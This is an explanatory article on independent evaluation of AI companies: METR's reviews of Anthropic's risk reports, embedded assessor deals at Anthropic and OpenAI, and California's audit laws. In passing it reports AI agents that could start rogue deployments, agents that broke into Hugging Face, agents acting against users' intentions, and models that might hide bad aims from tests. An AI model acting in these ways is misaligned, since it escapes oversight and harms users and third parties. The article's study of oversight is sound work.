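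METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, while the published one listed three and nine, mostly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. The corrections improved the report, but they also meant that readers saw a cleaner version than the one Anthropic had first considered ready for review.

### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

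In 2026 METR began to publish its opinion of a report's original text as well as the revised one. Anthropic published a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February. METR started its official review the next day and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. After Anthropic revised the report, METR wrote a second review, which dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) advised readers to rely on the review of the original version.

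Anthropic had removed five passages from the public report, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted all five redactions but corrected some of the stated reasons. One passage withheld as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive, and the passage withheld for public safety was partly about operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside. A reader without access to the redacted text could not have made these criticisms.

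METR again agreed with the main conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was less satisfied with the argument. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests, and it found little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR's confidence came partly from the fact that the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

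Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look better at secretly doing side tasks than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments. Even an error that exaggerated the danger was evidence about how carefully Anthropic had checked its work.

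### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

METR's most critical review concerned a different danger, that AI could take over research and development, or R&D, in fields such as weapons or AI itself and make progress too fast for anyone to control. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model was very low. The argument went roughly as follows:

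1. Opus 4.6 can't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore can't automate AI research as a whole.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model can't automate those either.
4. The risk is therefore very low.

Anthropic's models had reached top scores on most of its tests for the first step, so it could no longer rely on those tests and mainly used a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it.

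Five participants gave answers suggesting that the model could meet the threshold. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The figures below come from METR's two 2026 reviews.

| Answer | At first | After Anthropic followed up |
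|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (less than a 50% chance) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer to the question as intended | 0 | 1 |

One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and that it had counted the missing answer as a no. METR was a sceptical reviewer, but it was working from a summary and repeated the mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned about the missing answer only when Anthropic gave it more information about the follow-ups.

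The miscount matters less than the survey's other faults, because the survey would have been weak evidence even if the sixteenth person had clearly said no. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR objected most to the choice of answers. The most reassuring option was "less than a 50% chance". An employee would have ticked it whether they put the chance at 40% or 0.1%, so sixteen such answers can't support a claim that the risk is very low.

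The follow-up could also correct only mistaken yes answers. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the 16 would say yes after careful thought, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. One of the four then says no, and three of the other 12 say yes, making six yes answers in all. If the company questions only those six, three correct themselves, and the final count is three instead of four because nobody questions the person who wrongly said no. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

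METR also disliked the survey's wording. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", so employees could tell what answer the company expected. In the accountability experiments, knowing the expected answer was enough to shift people's stated views.

METR called the small sample a minor issue too. If the 16 had been a random selection of staff, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them said yes even if 17% of all staff would have. A larger survey would only measure opinion more precisely, and people who use a model every day can misjudge what it does for them. In an earlier METR trial, software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had actually made them about 19% slower. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated AI too, which would make the risk lower.

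The later steps of the argument also had gaps. METR thought that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this, and METR lacked the expertise to check it for biology or cybersecurity.

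### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had sent it further private evidence, which helped, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

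Part of that outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR's agreement in May is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had good grounds for thinking so in February. If the next model is much more capable, Anthropic will have to decide whether to release it without evidence from months of public use. METR sent Anthropic its final reviews seven weeks after starting. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report section nor the review covered.

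METR again wrote two versions. In the original, METR (2026) listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue. METR left it out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, and wrote that it had no issues with how Anthropic had presented the available evidence. Someone who read only the updated version would have thought Anthropic had described its survey accurately from the start. METR called the evidence inadequate in both versions, so correcting the description of the survey did not fix the argument.

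Publishing the first version of a risk report makes early mistakes more embarrassing, so a company might share drafts later or less freely. But if reviewers publish opinions only on corrected reports, outsiders can't learn how good the company's own checks are. They need to know this to judge the reports that get no outside review.

### The error that Anthropic found later

In August 2026 Anthropic revised another part of its February assessment after finding that, for 11 months, its filters against biological weapons had not covered the conversations of contractors who helped train its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a possible source of risk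 in its February report.

METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even if it had, it might have missed a problem that the company's own argument left out. Anthropic's admission deserves considerable weight because outsiders might never have learned of the problem otherwise. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, became somewhat more positive about Anthropic because it disclosed many things it could have withheld, provided it was not withholding the worst.

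Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, again from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

For the August report, Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the draft. The model was given access to internal messages, documents and code, and assessed whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and was broadly favourable, with three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One was that a section sounded more reassuring than the full record justified. Another was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms.

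A model can search far more internal material than METR has seen, and it has no career to protect. But Anthropic trained it, and it was one of the models whose safety was in question, so outsiders have little reason to trust its favorable findings. Its critical findings are more useful because a human reviewer with access to the same records could check them.

### Four companies at once

METR also tried assessing risks itself instead of commenting on a company's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

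METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then decided which of their private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

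The companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove or anonymise private details. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. METR itself judged what was important, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

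Any company could also have left without the public knowing, at any time before it approved the use of its private information. Four companies stayed, but readers don't know whether a fifth withdrew. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published report will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with AI companies, and that this influenced the option to leave quietly and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its findings. Its admissions make the report more believable, but they also give readers reason to suspect that the companies' private reports contained harsher details.

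### Reviews that inform but cannot stop a release

Judged by the five questions about clearance, these reviews are far from the British nuclear system. Anthropic sets the standard that its own models must meet, and it can change that standard. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The new definition may describe the danger better. In August the company said that its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

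Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous without having crossed one. If he is right, the companies' judgment matters more than the written thresholds, and a reviewer who checks only whether a model has crossed a threshold will miss the real basis for the decision.

METR saw much more evidence than the public did, though often only in summaries or written answers. It published its verdicts but had no power to block anything. When it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, the company did not have to withdraw the model, gather better evidence or even reply.

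The terms of METR's two 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic never did, and the only change it obtained was to the wording of one minor issue in the March review, because the original wording would have revealed too much about how it trained its models. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

A veto does less harm if people know that a review is under way. In the first numerical example, a pass from the independent checker raises belief that a decision is sound from 0.80 to 0.95. If the company blocks every failing review, a published pass still justifies a belief of 0.95, because the veto doesn't change which decisions pass. If no review is published, outsiders who knew about it can treat that as a fail, and they should then put the chance that the decision is unsound at 0.80. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was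 reviewing the reports, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. In the four-company pilot, outsiders would have learned nothing from a withdrawal, because they did not know which companies had joined.

The example assumes that the veto doesn't affect what the reviewer writes. A reviewer who wants to publish and be invited back may soften a verdict enough to avoid the veto. Outsiders would then see a published pass that is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

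### Whether moderate access is enough

Reviews like METR's can arguably give the public a fairly accurate picture without full access to a company. A careful risk report makes specific claims, and a reviewer who can read the hidden passages and question staff will find many of the weak ones. To mislead such a reviewer about something important, several employees would usually have to lie, and hundreds of their colleagues could read the report. METR found both the doubtful claim about training and the missing survey answer by asking for more detail, without searching the company's records itself.

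But METR found these mistakes at a company that was willing to answer its questions. Employees are more likely to make the facts sound better than they are, or not look very hard, than to lie outright, and this is harder to catch. A company that expects an answer to be bad news can reply vaguely and let the deadline pass.

The company also chooses its reviewer. Anthropic invited an organisation that has criticised it publicly, which is to its credit, but a company that expected a bad verdict could look for a more agreeable reviewer. The trust's right to approve reviewers reduces this danger at Anthropic. Keeping the same reviewer creates the same problem as keeping the same auditor for many years, and METR has now agreed with the main conclusion of three Anthropic reports.

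All three reviews also took place when METR thought the overall risk was low. Anthropic could accept criticism of its evidence because it didn't have to delay or withdraw anything. If METR had concluded that Opus 4.6 was too dangerous to use, Anthropic would have had to choose between giving up a lucrative product and publicly overruling its own reviewer. Anthropic would have had far more reason to dispute the findings, use its veto or choose a different reviewer next time, and METR would have had far more to lose by being wrong. Nobody yet knows how either would behave in that situation.

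## Evaluators working inside AI companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports started from documents that Anthropic had written, so METR could easily miss a problem that the company had overlooked, such as the gap in the contractors' filters. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access to its non-public models, records or staff. Such an assessor may come across things that nobody at the company thought to report.

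Anthropic made a similar case in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators with an employee's access could follow a model through its training and see how the company decides what to do with it. They could then check for themselves whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, instead of asking the company.

### How much each kind of audit takes on trust

The four AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor has to believe without checking. A level 1 auditor can mainly draw conclusions about one system. For example, the auditor might test a model thoroughly but have to take the company's word that customers will get the same version.

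At level 2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. The company-wide scope matters because a model can pass every test while staff use it internally with weaker safeguards. Level 3 leaves fewer assumptions unchecked, and at level 4 the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for developers of the most advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

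Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would have more work if companies accepted the proposal. These contributors also have more experience than most people with what companies withhold.

An assessor who works inside the company but sees only files that the company has selected still takes most things on trust, so working on site doesn't by itself raise an audit to a higher level.

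### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of serious incidents. It wanted the researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases, across several companies, of agents acting against their users' intentions.

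OpenAI let in three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for such work, although companies including OpenAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If they had finished on schedule, they would have written their report from an incomplete record. They could also spot a gap only if the files they had gave some sign of it.

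There was far too much material for three people to read. As Mother Jones notes, they acknowledge in their report that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They also acknowledge that their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. The report's facts are therefore more reliable than its tone, since a mild phrase may reflect diplomacy.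 The researchers set out to understand how the agents behaved, and did not judge whether OpenAI's staff had been careless.

### Promises in September, bargaining in October

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly. As a first step, he promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would also give evaluators "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

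OpenAI then published principles for outside assessments, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases and check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff had followed the conditions in them, and whether its training methods rewarded deception. Companies would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

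The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. According to The Indian Express, two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One proposal would have had employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would have barred evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once.

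Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of the unnamed people said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October. The accounts are partly compatible, since a company can remove the most important passages from a report without having approval over all of it.

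### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The company said it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

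Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits. However, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of a model's design, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The team must keep its work from METR colleagues, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets but prevents those colleagues from checking the team's reasoning.

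Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are better than those for METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which gave Anthropic a veto.

Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR is the only group at the highest, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Some findings on this subject could help an attacker, but Anthropic's right of approval also covers findings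 that would only embarrass the company. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks, and acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they report to an authority that can give the bank orders. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued that six people can't audit a leading AI company, in comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork and that much would go unreviewed. A small team can still do useful work if it picks its own questions, but finding no problems outside those areas would be weak evidence that none exist.

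### What METR learned from deeper access

A METR report from November 2026 suggests how much more an evaluator can learn from internal data. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's employee survey but had not measured how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

For the later investigation, METR obtained internal benchmark scores, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial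 acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds.

This bears on Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company would cross if the pace of progress doubled. Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. That is debatable, because METR's best estimate was that the pace had about doubled in total, and it attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. But outsiders now also had an estimate from a group that had seen the internal data, so they no longer had to rely on Anthropic's judgment alone.

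METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore couldn't check the estimate properly. According to Mowshowitz, the terms let Anthropic redact anything, but METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Those terms allow much broader redactions than the categories announced in October. However, METR's investigation had already been running for months by then, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will apply the October terms.

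METR still took a good deal on trust. It worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who collected data and did some of the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive to share. METR changed its mind several times about what might slow further progress as it received more detail, so deeper access matters, and METR's latest view may not be final.

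### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups:

- Apollo Research will put a team of six in the company for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct training.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding some actions over others. It also plans a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
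- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

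The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of the groups at OpenAI. Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
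| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model designs | OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests | OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Conversations | Staff can talk as they would to a colleague | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Approved staff, and others once OpenAI has been involved |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
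| Comments on redactions | Whether they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions | How they affected the conclusions |
| Publication | No company veto | No results on models used only inside OpenAI | Nothing based on conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Transluce will take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and supply equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

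If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which can halt a release and will receive the unredacted findings. The committee may therefore have read the full findings about a dangerous internal model while the public hears nothing about it.

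### Secrets and embarrassment

Some of these terms clearly protect secrets. An evaluator rarely needs to read customers' messages, and a rival could benefit from knowing a model's design. Setting narrow categories in advance also makes it harder for a company to label a passage confidential after seeing that it is damaging. But the wording in Transluce's agreement, "other non-public information", could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor learns.

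Other terms could protect either a secret or a reputation, depending on the case. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep results on internal models private, because competitors could learn from them how far its research has advanced. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so the ban on publishing such results covers the kind of system that caused the incident. If OpenAI decided that a model was too dangerous to release, Transluce could never publish its results on that model, even if they would help outsiders judge OpenAI's safety work.

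The case for giving a company time to fix a problem before publication depends on whether attackers could exploit the finding. If an assessor finds a way to get weapons advice from a public model, the company should fix the flaw before others read about it. If the assessor finds that training has rewarded deception, attackers could not exploit the news, and delay mainly helps the company present the problem as solved.

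The rule about attestation, OpenAI's formal confirmation of what employees tell Apollo, is also reasonable, because an engineer may be mistaken or repeat a rumour. But a company can confirm selectively. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten reassuring things and ten troubling ones, and Apollo can't prove any of them independently. If OpenAI confirms all the reassuring statements and four of the troubling ones, a report limited to confirmed statements will be far too favourable. Because Apollo has the right to report refusals, readers would know that six statements were missing, but not what they were.

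OpenAI could reject an assessor's proposed staff member for being a security risk or for being a well-informed critic, and outsiders couldn't tell which. Assessors could reduce this doubt by publishing how many of their nominees the company rejected. Transluce has similarly promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

### Ties between assessors and companies

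Assessors who work in a company's office for months depend less on its written account, but they also get to know the people whose work they may have to criticise, which can make them less independent.

Many evaluators already know people who work at AI companies. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

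The field has only a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have met the people they assess. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people who could find a subtle error. Disclosing the ties lets readers take them into account, but it doesn't make an assessor more willing to embarrass a friend.

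Anthropic's first embedded partner, the consulting firm Accenture, has a commercial tie to the company. Anthropic chose Accenture in September 2026, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work itself, although it thinks pooled or government money should eventually fund such work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

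On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. One of their minimum conditions was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so it seems to fail that condition if this work is significant. Accenture could hurt its own sales by judging a Claude model harshly.

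### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, even though it had reason to present the agreement favourably. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She told NPR that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

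Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but agreed that the arrangement fell short of what Altman had promised.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and help establish good practice. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

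The reply is partly convincing. Anthropic also said in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A short pilot lets both sides learn how to handle secrets before they share more, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027. But Altman set a standard when he promised employee-like access. Anthropic had also given METR something close to that a month before OpenAI announced its agreements, so a lack of industry rules can't by itself explain the narrower terms. The terms of the 2027 assessment will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than its statement is.

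Evaluators have little power to insist on better terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that refuses poor terms may get no access, but accepting them lets the company say that outsiders have examined it. Published contract terms help readers decide how much weight to give such an examination.

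### AEF-1 and METR's proposals

Some standards exist, but companies don't have to follow them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it answer questions about the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest. Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the forum, so he has a role in both the standard and one of the groups using it.

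NPR gives an example of what the standard can reveal. SecureBio agreed to five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release and received four, even after reducing the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A reader who knew only that SecureBio had tested Astra would have given the test more weight than it deserved. The disclosure didn't get SecureBio more time, however, and AEF-1 can't force a company to provide it. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI, by comparison, come to about 30 business days before subtracting holidays.

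In October 2026, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. It also proposed alignment assessments, which would look for the worst outcomes a company's agents might plausibly cause. Ideally, the assessors would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. They could then design and run their own experiments, including with the company's training code, instead of only judging tests its staff had chosen.

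OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's first assessment would be narrower than this. METR will choose its own priorities, but only within a single training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. If METR finds nothing alarming, outsiders will learn something about that run, but much less about the models OpenAI trained in other ways.

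## How AI laws and public bodies divide the roles

OpenAI decides how much its assessors may see, and it can turn down an assessor whose terms it dislikes. A law could take both choices away from AI companies. Several legislatures have passed laws on outside checks since 2024, but many of the duties had not taken effect by November 2026, and some of the most demanding measures were still proposals.

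### What California has signed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to determine who qualifies as an independent verification organization, an outside body with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they propose to use (signed text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for them (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

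Neither law requires an AI company to hire anyone, and companies still write much of the standard. An earlier law, SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework that they design themselves. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to manage their own risks and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where suitable ones exist. Because the field has few agreed methods, auditors will often have to choose their own.

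The laws give auditors no right to see a company's evidence. An auditor must describe any important gaps in its access, such as having too little time to finish its tests. But the auditor gives this report to the company, and neither of them has to publish it. The state's register will show an auditor's certifications and procedures. Verification organizations must also report to the state every year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found in any model.

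These laws don't let anyone refuse the release of an AI system. The auditor suggests how to fix the faults it finds, but the company may ignore the advice. If someone later sues over harm from the system, the court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

An early version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Legislators removed both the certificates and the legal protection. The state will now vouch for some auditors' expertise, and it must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

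The original deadlines were January 2028 for the verification rules and January 2029 for the register. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved these deadlines up to May and December 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order did not change AB 1405's ban on unregistered people selling these audits, which still starts in January 2029. The register could therefore be open for a year before any auditor has to join it.

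### What the independence rules miss

AB 1405 prohibits auditors from evaluating their own work, which accountants call a self-review threat. This includes any system, control or assessment that they materially designed or operated for the client. A firm that helped a company monitor its training runs could not then audit that monitoring.

The rule seems aimed at work an auditor did for the client, and probably doesn't cover the auditor's own earlier verdicts. The law doesn't require auditor rotation either, although the agency can add its own professional standards and could require rotation later.

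The law restricts moves from a company to its auditor more than moves the other way. Someone who recently worked for the company on the matters under audit has to wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

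Some important assessments may fall outside these rules. An earlier version of SB 813 included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" among the regulated audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final laws cover only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its published safety framework seems to qualify, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. A general judgment about whether a model is dangerous might not qualify, so an assessor making one might not be bound by AB 1405's independence rules.

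SB 813 lets verification organizations charge market rates to the companies they assess but bans fees that depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious kind of bribe. The organizations can still fear losing next year's contract, though, and some of the pressure on evaluators has little to do with fees.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, CalMatters reported. METR doesn't charge the companies, but it depends on them for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*. She asks what they leave unsaid to keep their access.

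Evaluators who refuse fees may also need expensive computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A small nonprofit would struggle to pay that much for each investigation.

### The proposals of November 2026

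Newsom's executive order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws. The Government Operations Agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report it prepared with the state's emergency office and four outside experts. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts.

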